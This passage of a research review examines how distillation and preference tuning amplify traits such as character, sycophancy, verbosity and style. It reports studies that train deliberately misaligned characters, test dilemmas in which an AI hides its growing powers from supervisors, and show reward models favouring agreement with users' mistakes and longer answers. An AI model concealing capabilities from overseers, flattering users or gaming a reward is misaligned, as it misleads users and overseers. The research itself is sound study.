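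Chen and colleagues used a value of 0.1 in the first three rounds and saw no such swings. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 60.8, 62.1 and then 63.0. In the fourth round they raised the value to 5.0, and the score reached 63.2. They recommend larger values near the target for stability, which agrees with the formula. A benchmark average doesn't measure how often a trait appears, but it would be unlikely to rise steadily through swings of that size. Each round made two passes over the data at a low learning rate, so training probably stopped far short of the ideal solution.

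### Extrapolating past a teacher on purpose

Some researchers want the student to go past its teacher. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show that on-policy distillation with reverse KL is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning. The reward for a response is log[q(y)/r(y)], where r is a third model, the reference, and a KL penalty keeps the student near that reference. In ordinary on-policy distillation, reward and penalty have equal weight and the reference cancels out. Yang and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor λ, and the ideal student then satisfies, up to a constant,

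log s(y) = log q(y) + (λ − 1) × ( log q(y) − log r(y) ).

With λ above 1, the student moves past the teacher in the direction from the reference to the teacher. If the reference is the original student, this is the DPO solution with λ = 1/β. This λ is therefore the inverse of the λ in SPIN, and a β of 0.1 corresponds to a λ of 10.

Yang and colleagues first tested this by using reinforcement learning to turn copies of Qwen3-4B into specialist teachers for different domains, then distilling them back into the original model. With λ between 0 and 1, the student's performance and the length of its answers fell between those of the original model and the teacher. With λ above 1, one student outperformed all the specialists, which no other method in the comparison did consistently.

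When the teacher was larger than the student, using the teacher from before reinforcement learning as the reference, instead of the student, improved the results further. The direction of extrapolation then contains only what that training changed, rather than every difference between the two models. This method requires more computation and access to the earlier version of the teacher. The equivalent for character training would be to take the rejected answers from GLM 4.5 Air without the constitution, so that the pairs differ in character and little else.

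*A Stronger Teacher Within* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same objective to mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their component networks, or experts, for each token. The researchers built a teacher by activating more experts in a copy of the model and training it further. They then distilled it back into the original configuration, which needs less compute, with λ above 1. The final students often surpassed their teachers on tests of mathematics, code and science. Extrapolation may not fully explain this, since the small agents on household tasks also surpassed their teachers with ordinary on-policy distillation.

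These experiments measure whether answers are correct. The objective doesn't distinguish a teacher's skills from its other habits, so the same factor should also exaggerate a leaning or a mannerism.

### Eleven characters on eleven scales

*Side Effects of Character Training* (2026), an anonymous preprint, is the broadest test of how character training affects a model's other traits. It takes Qwen2.5-7B students trained on 11 of these characters and scores each one on all 11 constitutions. The paper was under review at a machine-learning conference and does not appear to have been published yet.

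The scoring method comes from *EigenBench* (2025), which used it on a Llama model trained to be loving and concluded that the method could detect the training. Models judge one another without a fixed answer key. In each comparison, two models respond to the same moral dilemma, such as whether an AI system should accept help in hiding its growing powers from the officials who supervise it. A third model reads both responses and a constitution, comments on how well each response fits, and picks one or declares a tie. The judge sees the responses without the names of the models that wrote them, and those models respond without seeing the constitution.

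A statistical model turns these choices into a table of how much each judge favours each model. The final scores give more weight to judges that themselves score well. If t is a model's share of the total score and N is the number of models, its rating is

Elo = 1500 + 400 log₁₀(N × t).

The preprint reports each trained model's rating minus the original Qwen model's. A gain of 156 points means that a model's share is about 2.5 times the original's, not that the trait appears 2.5 times as often.

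On average, a student gained 156 points on the constitution it was trained on. The largest gains were for sycophancy (+241), humour (+226) and the mathematical character (+223). The student trained for goodness gained only 15 points on goodness, and every other student lost points on that scale, including the one trained to be loving. The preprint suggests that Qwen's original post-training had already brought its goodness score close to the highest it could easily reach, so almost any further change lowered it.

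The most striking off-target shift was in the student trained to be sarcastic, which gained 140 points on the misalignment constitution, more than the 115 gained by the student trained to be misaligned. The misaligned student also gained 52 points on sarcasm.

How bad the shift is depends on how the judges read sarcasm. In one of the preprint's examples, a system that manages a city's traffic can hide its expanded control from city officials. The sarcastic student cheerfully agrees to the plan and calls the system an "autonomous traffic dictator". A human reader would probably take this as an attack on the plan, but a judge model that takes the irony literally, or counts the mockery as hostility, will rate the answer as misaligned. When the researchers prompted the original Qwen model to be sarcastic instead of training it, the link between sarcasm and misalignment disappeared. They report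 that the judges treated the prompted sarcasm as an obvious performance.

The method also assumes that models which fit a constitution better are better judges of it. That is reasonable for kindness but, as the preprint acknowledges, doubtful for misalignment, because a misaligned model may not judge honestly. Three commercial models (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also served as judges to ensure that some were competent. Even if the judges were reliable, the sarcastic student's lead over the misaligned one (25 points, or a share about 15% larger) would be a weak basis for ranking it higher.

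All the students in the main experiment came from one base model, and all the scenarios were dilemmas about AI risk, which are unlikely to bring out poetry or mathematics. The preprint is also unclear about which training it tested. It says it uses the models Maiya and colleagues released, which went through both stages, but its appendix lists different LoRA settings and says the scores come from the end of DPO.

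Maiya and colleagues' own results may show a similar side effect in the same base model. They report no notable loss of ability except in the misaligned character. But on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the Qwen student trained on the "flourishing" constitution fell from 54.7% to 47.9%, even though that character is supposed to tell hard truths. The student trained on the "loving" constitution fell to 47.4%. The standard errors are about 1.2 points. The corresponding Gemma students didn't get worse.

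The preprint tracked the loving character's score through training. Much of the gain came early in DPO, and some intermediate versions scored higher than the final DPO version. The highest score came after the self-reflection stage. If DPO had been moving steadily towards the extreme solution in the formula, the score should have kept rising until DPO ended.

### Did the students pass their teacher?

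None of these studies measures the teacher, GLM 4.5 Air with the constitution in its prompt, on the same scale as its students, so we cannot calculate a transfer ratio for any of the 11 characters. Adding the prompted teacher to the models that judge one another would have made this possible.

The closest substitute for the teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, is the original Qwen model with the constitution as its system prompt. On the mathematical constitution, prompted Qwen scored 26 points below unprompted Qwen, while the trained student scored 223 points above unprompted Qwen. But GLM 4.5 Air may play the character much better than prompted Qwen does. Prompted Qwen also largely refused to act misaligned, so it would have been a poor teacher for the misaligned character.

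Maiya and colleagues offer indirect evidence that training strengthens preferences. They gave a model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. GLM 4.5 Air, which had also been the teacher, judged which trait the answer showed. After 25,000 such choices among about 150 traits, the trained models' trait ratings were spread much more widely than the original models', meaning they favored some traits and avoided others more strongly. Ideal DPO with a small β would strengthen preferences in this way, but so would faithful imitation of a teacher with strong preferences.

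The three base models also became more alike, with the average rank correlation between their trait preferences rising from 0.44 before training on the loving constitution to 0.87 after. In the formula, students that start further from the teacher overshoot by more, which makes different students less alike. The convergence is therefore mild evidence that training stopped early, but a teacher with very strong preferences could also produce it by outweighing the differences between the students.

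A replication on larger models suggests that the starting model still matters. mo's blog post *Open Character Training*, which shares the paper's title, applies the recipe for sycophancy to Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The smaller model began to agree that the Earth is flat, while the larger one praised the user's curiosity but kept to the facts. The larger model's trait preferences also changed less, with a rank correlation between preferences before and after training of 0.70, compared with 0.42 for the smaller model. Each trait appeared in only about 28 comparisons, which by itself would lower both correlations.

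The post also tries reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on similar pairs. This changed the 8-billion-parameter model's preferences far more than DPO and self-reflection had, and their correlation with the original model's preferences was only 0.14. The answers became short and repetitive, and many opened with the same phrase. Training again from the original model with a stronger KL penalty removed the repetition, but the model did not become sycophantic. According to mo, the reward model had learned to recognise the teacher's style and not the character. The invented example with the teacher's favourite wording would fail in the same way.

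### The failure to teach pirate speech

Another group of researchers failed to teach a much simpler character with DPO. They tried to train Qwen3-30B to talk like a pirate, using preferred answers in pirate speech and rejected answers in ordinary English, both written by a Llama model. The ideal solution for these pairs is proportional to p(y), Qwen's original probability of answer y, times the ratio of Llama's pirate and ordinary probabilities for y raised to the power 1/β. A model that reached this solution would talk like a pirate nearly all the time, but the trained model kept talking normally.

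The researchers tried longer training, higher learning rates and a variant of DPO. Lowering β worked best. The model then spoke like a pirate some of the time, but it also broke down on ordinary prompts and mathematics, and sometimes produced only strings of brackets and asterisks.

One possible reason is that the loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. Suppose a pirate answer starts with a log-probability of −200 and an ordinary one with −60, and training moves them to −190 and −100. With β = 0.1, the predicted probability that the pirate answer is preferred is σ(0.1 × (10 + 40)), or 99.3%, and the loss is close to zero. But the pirate answer is still e⁹⁰ times less likely than the ordinary one. The student has reduced the loss mainly by making the rejected text less likely, and the probability it took away can go to text that is neither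 pirate speech nor ordinary English. With a lower β, the difference has to be larger before the loss gets close to zero, which fits both the partial success and the damage.

Another researcher repeated the experiment and got the same failure. Adding the sentence "Play the role of a fictional character in your response" to every prompt, in both training and testing, helped. With this change, a larger model, Qwen3-235B, answered like a pirate on about 60% of new prompts. The researcher concluded that DPO works only if two conditions hold. The first is that the model represents the difference between the two kinds of answer well, which should improve with size. The second, which the role-play sentence helps to meet, is presumably that the behaviour isn't too unlikely at the start. One of the original group found the second condition convincing but doubted that size matters much, since small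 models already understand pirate speech.

Maiya and colleagues used the same method with β = 0.1, and their sarcastic and poetic students did learn to speak in character. Their extra SFT term may explain this, because it raises the probability of the preferred answer directly. The pirate group considered such a term, but they had turned to DPO because SFT on another model's answers often made their students worse at mathematics, while DPO on contrasting pairs did not.

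## Ordinary post-training: when values move and when style does

The pairs used to teach characters and pirate speech were designed to differ in one trait, whereas in ordinary preference data a person or a model just picks the better of two answers. Bhatia and colleagues tracked models' stances through ordinary post-training and found that SFT did the most to set them, while preference tuning usually changed them less. The two answers in a typical pair express similar values and differ mostly in length, tone and style, so the consistent differences that training can amplify are mostly stylistic.

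### Stances from the fine-tuning data

Bhatia and colleagues used four pretrained models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. They trained separate copies of each model on two SFT datasets. WildChat contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. Alpaca contains about 52,000 exercises answered by text-davinci-003, also from OpenAI. Because another model wrote the responses in both datasets, training on either is a form of distillation.

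At regular checkpoints, the researchers estimated each model's value distribution from its answers to 550 questions on 11 topics. The questions come from PRISM, a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries. For each stance, the drift magnitude is its share at the end of a training stage minus its share at the start. The drift time is the fraction of the stage completed before the share comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value.

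Training on WildChat raised Llama-3-3B's neutral share on immigration by 0.38, and the model had nearly reached its peak after 9% of training (a drift time of 0.09). Training on Alpaca changed the same model's neutral share by only 0.01 but raised support by 0.15. Models trained on WildChat were also more neutral on the other topics.

The stances in the data are consistent with this. Among training examples that resembled the test questions, 72.3% of those in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. The researchers classified 500 of the neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced answers. Much of the neutrality the students learned may therefore be GPT-3.5's habit of declining to answer. These percentages come from different prompts than the 550 questions, so they can't be used as the teacher's level in a transfer ratio.

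### Preference pairs with similar values

The researchers then continued training with three preference-tuning methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) first trains a reward model on the pairs, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the student's reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from the SFT model. DPO uses the SFT model as its reference. SimPO uses no reference model. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers and trains the student to favor the preferred one by a fixed margin.

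The pairs came from two public datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 pairs each. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this training caused "minimal to no value drift", which they attribute to a small value gap in the data. By their estimates, the two answers in most pairs expressed nearly the same stances. DPO does not amplify a stance that is equally common in preferred and rejected answers, because the ratio of the two frequencies is 1 and stays 1 under any exponent.

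"Minimal" is a poor description of the changes in their UltraFeedback table. SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and support for immigration by 0.18. PPO raised them by 0.20 and 0.11. The 0.15 rise that Alpaca produced on immigration counts as evidence that SFT shapes values, so SimPO's 0.18 rise should also count as a change. DPO moved support by 0.07 at most, but it also raised opposition by 0.06 to 0.10. In all nine combinations of topic and method in the table, the neutral share fell and support rose.

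One plausible reason is that the SFT model often declined to take a position, while the preferred answers in UltraFeedback engaged with the question. Preference tuning would then erode neutrality even when both answers in each pair leaned the same way. The researchers did not test this explanation. The safer conclusion is that preference tuning on common datasets usually moves stances less than SFT does, though some exceptions are as large as some effects of SFT.

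### Pairs that disagree on purpose

To test whether the data or the methods limited the drift, Bhatia and colleagues built answer pairs with a large value gap. For each of 9,453 prompts related to the 11 topics, a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters wrote one answer that supported a value and one that opposed it. They trained one set of students to prefer the supporting answers and another to prefer the opposing ones. The table shows how much the share of the preferred stance changed in Llama-3-3B after SFT on WildChat.

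| Method | Immigration, support preferred | Immigration, opposition preferred | Abortion, support preferred | Abortion, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.43 | 0.00 |

Preference tuning can overturn the stances set by SFT if the preference pairs disagree strongly enough and the tuning method allows it. Bhatia and colleagues add that DPO amplifies stances the model already leans towards and moves it only partway towards others. The immigration results loosely fit this pattern, but on abortion the model moved at least as far towards opposition as towards support.

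They attribute the differences to the form of each loss. PPO's KL penalty holds the model near its SFT version, and a weaker penalty did allow more drift. SimPO is supposed to stop once the preferred answer is ahead by the margin, but changing the margin made little difference, which is surprising if the margin is what stops it. The learning rate is a simpler possible explanation, because DPO's was twenty times as high as that of the other two methods.

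PPO doesn't always leave a model's values unchanged either. When opposition to immigration was the preferred stance, PPO after SFT on Alpaca raised the model's opposition by 0.37, compared with 0.26 for DPO. These figures may be wrong, because the paper reports identical drift magnitudes for Llama-3-3B and Qwen3-4B on every topic, and at least one set must be a mistake.

The value gap also can't explain all of SimPO's effect. Training with SimPO raised support for immigration slightly more on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs (0.18) than on pairs built to reward support (0.15), and the same was true for climate action (0.27 and 0.24). UltraFeedback has more than six times as many pairs, so training on it lasted much longer, but something other than a contrast in stance must still have moved the model.

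### When a majority becomes near unanimity

If preferred answers are consistently a little longer, plainer or more flattering than rejected ones, training pushes the model in that direction. Evidence of this shift usually comes from comparing the model with its version before preference tuning. A student overshoots when it goes further in that direction than its teacher, which may be either the model that wrote the preferred answers or the judge that picked them. Comparing the student with its earlier version can't show overshoot, because a student still approaching its teacher has also changed.

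A judge that only picks answers has no writing habits to measure, so its level must be defined another way, such as by how often it prefers a given kind of answer. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that, when groups of people disagree, preference tuning with a KL penalty can produce the majority's favourite far more often than the population prefers it.

Suppose 60% of judges prefer a long answer to a short one, and the student starts by writing each half of the time. A reward model that fits these judgments scores the long answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The ideal student multiplies its odds of writing the long answer by exp(0.41/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. With β = 1, it writes long answers 60% of the time, matching the share of judges who prefer them. With β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and it writes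 them 98% of the time.

Always choosing the majority's favourite is correct if the goal is to please as many people as possible with each answer. It is an overshoot only if the student is supposed to reproduce the spread of opinion among voters.

The exaggeration can also begin before the student trains, in a reward model or a language-model judge that stands in for people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared both kinds of judge with people on answers altered to be longer, more structured, vaguer, more sycophantic or heavier in jargon. On its measure of miscalibration, reward models were more than 50% off for vagueness and jargon but about 15% off for structure. Language-model judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. A student that matched such a judge perfectly could still exaggerate these features beyond what people prefer.

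### Longer answers

Length was the first of these effects to draw wide attention. *λ-GRPO* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Singhal and colleagues, who found that much of the reward gain from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came from longer answers.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on a reward model's scores. Its average answer on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark, grew throughout training, from 1,171 tokens before tuning to 2,343 after. With a correction that rescales the reward to discourage needless length, the average stayed at 1,178 tokens while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so better answers did not require the extra length. If the reward model gave ever higher scores to longer answers, the student was learning what the reward model favored, and there was no target length for it to overshoot.

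DPO can lengthen answers even though it uses no reward model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that its gradient encourages verbosity when preferred answers are systematically longer. This happens because DPO adds up log-probabilities over all tokens. Suppose the preferred answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one 200, and the student gives the end-of-response token a probability of 1% at every position. If the student lowers that to 0.5%, the log-probability of every other token rises by about 0.005. The long answer gains 1.5 and the short one 1.0, while both lose the same amount at the final token. The preferred answer's log-probability therefore rises by 0.5 relative to the rejected one's, although the student has learned only to keep writing. SimPO averages over tokens instead, which removes nearly all of this advantage.

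Whether tuning makes a student model write more or less depends on the reward model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. An older model, DeBERTa, picked the correct solution 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. Four newer reward models did better with concise solutions. Among these, the gap was largest for a Llama-based model from AllenAI, which scored 81.2% on concise solutions and 56.2% on verbose ones. On such problems, a student tuned with one of the newer reward models might well write less.

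### Less varied answers

After post-training, models also tend to give similar answers when someone repeats a prompt. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute part of this to typicality bias, a preference among human judges for familiar text. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The answer to which a pretrained model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

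Their theory treats the reward as the sum of an answer's real usefulness, u(y), and a bonus for being typical:

reward(y) = u(y) + α log p(y),

where p(y) is the probability of answer y under the model before tuning. The ideal student under a KL penalty with weight β is then

s(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp( u(y)/β ).

Among equally useful answers, only the first factor matters, and it acts like a lower sampling temperature. If α and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, which is equivalent to a temperature of 0.5. A 70/30 split between two equally good jokes then becomes 84/16, even though the judges in this example would pick the more typical joke in only 52% of comparisons.

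Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another, so the bias is positive and statistically clear. These estimates can't be used directly in the formula, because they are based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

The same paper provides a test of how much this mechanism explains. Tülu 3 is an open family of models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. Zhang and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter versions continue poems and scored how much each version's answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, from 0% for identical to 100%. The pretrained model scored 45.4%, the SFT version 20.8% and the DPO version 10.8%. DPO nearly halved the remaining variety, but about 70% of the total loss came during SFT, before training used any judge's preferences.

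Prompting can recover some of the lost variety. When the researchers asked the model for five answers with a probability for each, the score after DPO was about 30%.

The stage at which a model's answers lose variety depends on the training data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed several versions of OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters, sampling 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks. The table gives the change at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety in meaning.

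| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 wrote the SFT answers for the Think version. The Instruct version started from the Think version after SFT, then trained on answers from a wider range of sources. This restored some variety, so DPO had more of it to remove. RL-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with rewards based mostly on answers that a program can check.

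Part of the decline is an improvement, because some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the decline remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% remained on one programming test.

Less varied answers don't necessarily express fewer stances. On PRISM, the source of the questions on immigration and abortion, the Think version's answers lost 78% of their variety. Yet a classifier still labeled its answers to the same prompt as contradicting one another more often than agreeing, while the Instruct version's answers mostly agreed. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether the contradictions reflect several real stances or incoherence.

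All these figures compare a student with its own pretrained model. Its teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, may answer just as uniformly as it does. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's variety with that of its training target, which is the comparison needed to detect overshoot. Students were less or more varied than the target, depending on the model and dataset, and SFT could bring them closer in both cases.

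### More agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. It is partly style and partly value, since a warmer tone is harmless in a way that confirming a mistake is not. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when tuning on a reward increases it. Let p be the share of a model's answers that agree with a user's false belief. Under a KL penalty with weight β, ideal training changes this share by

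p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of exp(reward/β) over agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. If p is 20% and m₁ is twice m₀, the share rises to 33%. If the model never agrees to begin with, p is 0 and nothing changes.

With a strong penalty, whether sycophancy rises or falls depends only on which kind of answer has the higher average reward. With a weak penalty, rare answers with very high rewards can determine the result. Suppose every correction earns 1, while 90% of agreeing answers earn 0 and the other 10% earn 5. Corrections have the higher average, 1 compared with 0.5, and with β = 10 sycophancy falls. With β = 1, m₁ is about 15.7 and m₀ about 2.7, so sycophancy rises, because training concentrates on the few very well-written agreeing answers that earn 5.

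Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each, they instructed a model to write 64 answers endorsing the error and 64 correcting it, then scored them with the reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, sampling more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one increased sycophancy, while on the others it reduced it. The scored answers may differ from what the model would write without those instructions.

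The formula attributes the bias to the judges, but human judges show it only weakly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three human preference datasets and found that the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, with many ties. The differences were often largest when the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

Preference pairs that contain no visible flattery can even make a model more sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement in OLMo 3 more than doubled during DPO. In some of the pairs, a GPT judge chose the preferred answer. In the others, a strong model wrote the preferred answer and a weak model wrote the rejected one. Training only on the strong-and-weak pairs made the model more sycophantic than training on the full dataset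 did, while training only on the judged pairs produced less than half the effect.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) identifies the two writers as Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. Its attempts to find a sycophantic signal in the data failed, and removing 30,000 suspicious pairs reduced the behaviour only slightly. The paper proposes that the student learns the difference between the two writers rather than the level of the better one.

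In that case a student's rate could exceed both models' rates. Suppose Qwen3-32B agreed with mistaken users 30% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 25%. Their log-odds differ by 0.25, so ideal DPO with β = 0.1 would raise the student's log-odds by 2.5. A student that started at 20% would end at about 75%. These rates are invented, and testing the idea on OLMo 3 requires Qwen3-32B's real rate on the same prompts. A rate that doubles during DPO has doubled relative to the SFT model, and could still be below the teacher's.

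*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found instead that DPO added only 2.2 percentage points of sycophancy in OLMo 3, compared with 8.0 from SFT and 11.7 from the final reinforcement learning stage. The first study had found no further change in that final stage. DPO added 7.2 points in Tülu 3, and a related method did not change sycophancy in SmolLM3.

Part of the disagreement may come from the tests, many of which count how often a model changes its answer after the user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that this rate mixes how far the user's claim moves a model with how firmly the model held its answer. If a claim lowers the log-odds of the right answer by 1, a model that gave it 60% drops to 36% and switches, while one that gave it 95% drops to 87% and doesn't. Only the first model looks sycophantic, even though the claim shifted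 both by the same log-odds. The paper compared 13 pretrained and post-trained checkpoints and found that post-training changes how firmly models hold their answers far more than how far the user's opinion moves them.

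## Students that copy a teacher's writing style

Preference tuning can exaggerate small differences in style between answers. SFT on a teacher's answers has no similar effect, but it copies style far more easily than knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers judged about 70% of the best student's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge and coding, the students did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse.

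| Measure | Base model (%) | Student (%) | ChatGPT (%) | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list where ChatGPT did | 13 | 81 | 83 | 0.97 |
| Writes a summary paragraph where ChatGPT did | 2 | 48 | 55 | 0.87 |
| Sounds authoritative | 57 | 98 | 98 | 1.00 |
| Correct factual answers, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 31 | −0.50 |
| Correct factual answers, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 31 | −0.45 |

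The first two rows measure how often the student follows ChatGPT's choice. ChatGPT doesn't always make the same choice twice, so its own score in these rows comes from a second answer to the same prompt. A student that put a list in every answer would score 100% on the first row, because that row doesn't penalize lists where ChatGPT wrote none.

Gudibande and colleagues think that the students lacked the knowledge behind ChatGPT's answers and that fine-tuning used too little text to supply it, about a thousandth as much as pretraining. A student that trains on facts it doesn't know may also learn to guess in a confident tone. The choice of prompts also affected accuracy. Training on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the factual test raised accuracy to 22% for the smaller student and 27% for the larger one, giving transfer ratios of 0.36 and 0.64.

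Later distillation has transferred much more skill on narrow tasks. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (Fang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary on-policy distillation to raise Qwen3-8B's average on six mathematics tests from 37.0% to 65.7%, closing 78% of the gap to its teacher, which scored 73.8%. Facts are still harder to transfer than skills, as in the synthetic experiments where students learned a new skill but not unseen facts. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a student with 600 million parameters that summarises and classifies articles closed 58% of the gap to its teacher in summary quality and about a third of the gap in classification. The student picked up its teacher's specificity but not its faithfulness to the source, and it still sometimes invented details when the article was short.

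### Style and mathematics in the training signal

Even when the goal is mathematical skill, much of the difference between teacher and student is in wording. Fang and colleagues had a student model, Qwen3-1.7B, write eight solutions to each of 1,024 mathematics questions, then had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen teacher score every token. They compared style tokens with mathematical tokens by the absolute value of the usual on-policy weight, log[teacher(token) / student(token)].

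They sorted the tokens with fixed phrase lists and textual rules that did not depend on any model's scores. Style tokens included "let's", "next" and "finally", labels such as "Answer" at the start of a line, and the symbols that mark headings and bold text. Mathematical tokens included numbers, operators, variables, technical terms and logical expressions. Formula delimiters, blank space and ordinary words such as "the" went into other groups.

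The two models' log-probabilities differed by an average of 1.226 on style tokens and 0.347 on mathematical ones, which correspond to differences in probability by factors of about 3.4 and 1.4. The average log-probability difference was 3.5 times as large for style tokens as for mathematical ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was 5.6 times as large.

Fang and colleagues also compared the student with its own pretrained version to see what its earlier post-training had changed. On GSM8K, these changes were 5.2 times as large on style tokens as on mathematical ones. They then kept a change only if the teacher differed from the student in the same direction, for example if post-training had made a token more likely and the teacher gave it a still higher probability. This filter removed 81% of the change on style tokens and 57% of the change on mathematical ones, which cut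 the ratio to 2.3. Applying the same filter to the differences between teacher and student lowered the ratio only from 5.6 to 3.8.

All these ratios describe the student before distillation, so they show how strongly the first updates would push on each kind of token, not how far the student's style or mathematics eventually moved. They are also averages per token. Mathematical tokens were about eight times as common as style tokens on the original questions, so mathematics had roughly twice the total weight of style. Some difference per token is natural, because both models predict a number copied from the line above with near certainty, while "next" and "then" are often interchangeable.

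Fang and colleagues used the student's own filtered changes as training weights and recalculated them every round. Their students beat students trained with ordinary on-policy distillation by 7.8 to 10.4 points on average, and the 8-billion-parameter student scored 76.1%, above its teacher's 73.8%. Less emphasis on style is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the style-to-mathematics ratio on the original questions was only slightly lower with the new weights (3.1) than with the ordinary ones (3.5). The teacher's agreement was essential, since a student trained without it ended up writing answers of 5 to 13 tokens, none of them correct.

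### Stock phrases, closing questions and length

Some teachers have stylistic habits that are easy to count. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) found "Let's solve this step by step" in 33% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to mathematics problems, and numbered step headings in every answer from Llama-3.3-70B. Students also copy patterns that are harder to see. In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues tried to identify a student's teacher from the student's output. Shared word sequences did not reliably identify the teacher, but students did imitate their teachers' sequences of parts of speech, such as two adjectives before a noun.

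Calculating a transfer ratio requires counts of the same habit in the teacher and the student. Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) report these counts in *Asking Back* for a habit they added deliberately to reveal unauthorised distillation. They prompted Llama-3.3-70B to end its answers with a follow-up question, then used LoRA to train small pretrained models on those answers.

The teacher asked such a question in 90.9% of its answers. On average, the Gemma students did so 89% as often, the OLMo students 81% as often and the Qwen students 45% as often. Without the prompt, the teacher asked one in only 0.2% of its answers. If the students' starting levels were similarly low, these percentages are close to their transfer ratios, and all three groups undershot the teacher.

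The result was different when only some of the training answers contained the follow-up question. The prompted teacher wrote about a fifth of the answers, so 17.85% of the whole set ended with a question. OLMo students trained on this set asked one in 31.99% of their answers. The transfer ratio is at least 1.79 if the students started below 17.85%. They overshot the teacher's rate after plain SFT, with no preference pairs to amplify the style. However, the teacher's rate comes from the training prompts and the students' rate from 561 other prompts with a different mix of chat, mathematics and code, which could account for part of the difference. Most other students in the experiment stayed below their teacher.

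Students can also pass a teacher in brevity. Ruan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation*, had a teacher score each token of a student's answer twice, once with a prompt that asks for little reasoning and once with a prompt that asks for a lot. The token's weight is

log[ teacher(token | little reasoning) / teacher(token | much reasoning) ].

In ordinary on-policy distillation, the weight on a token is zero once the student gives it the same probability as the teacher does. The weight used here doesn't include the student's probability, so it keeps pushing the student in the same direction after the two probabilities match.

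Qwen3.5-2B's average answer shrank from 2,840 tokens to 1,930, although its 4-billion-parameter teacher still used 2,670 when asked for little reasoning. The student started only 170 tokens above the teacher, which inflates the transfer ratio to 5.4. An older student, Qwen3-VL-2B, went from 2,120 tokens to 910 but stayed above its teacher's 550, a ratio of 0.77. Ruan and colleagues also counted boilerplate phrases, which fell from 13.4 per answer to 4.4, compared with the teacher's 9.5 (a ratio of 2.3), though shorter answers contain fewer such phrases anyway. Because this method rewards a contrast between two prompts, its overshoots are weak evidence about imitation, so the OLMo students are the only clear case of plain imitation passing a teacher on a counted stylistic habit.

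### Which model a student claims to be

A student can also start calling itself by its teacher's name, even if the name never appears in the training text. A researcher collected several models' answers to 1,000 everyday questions, removed everything that mentioned a model or an AI company, and fine-tuned other models on the rest. The fine-tuned models then answered 22 questions about their identity, such as who made them, eight times each.

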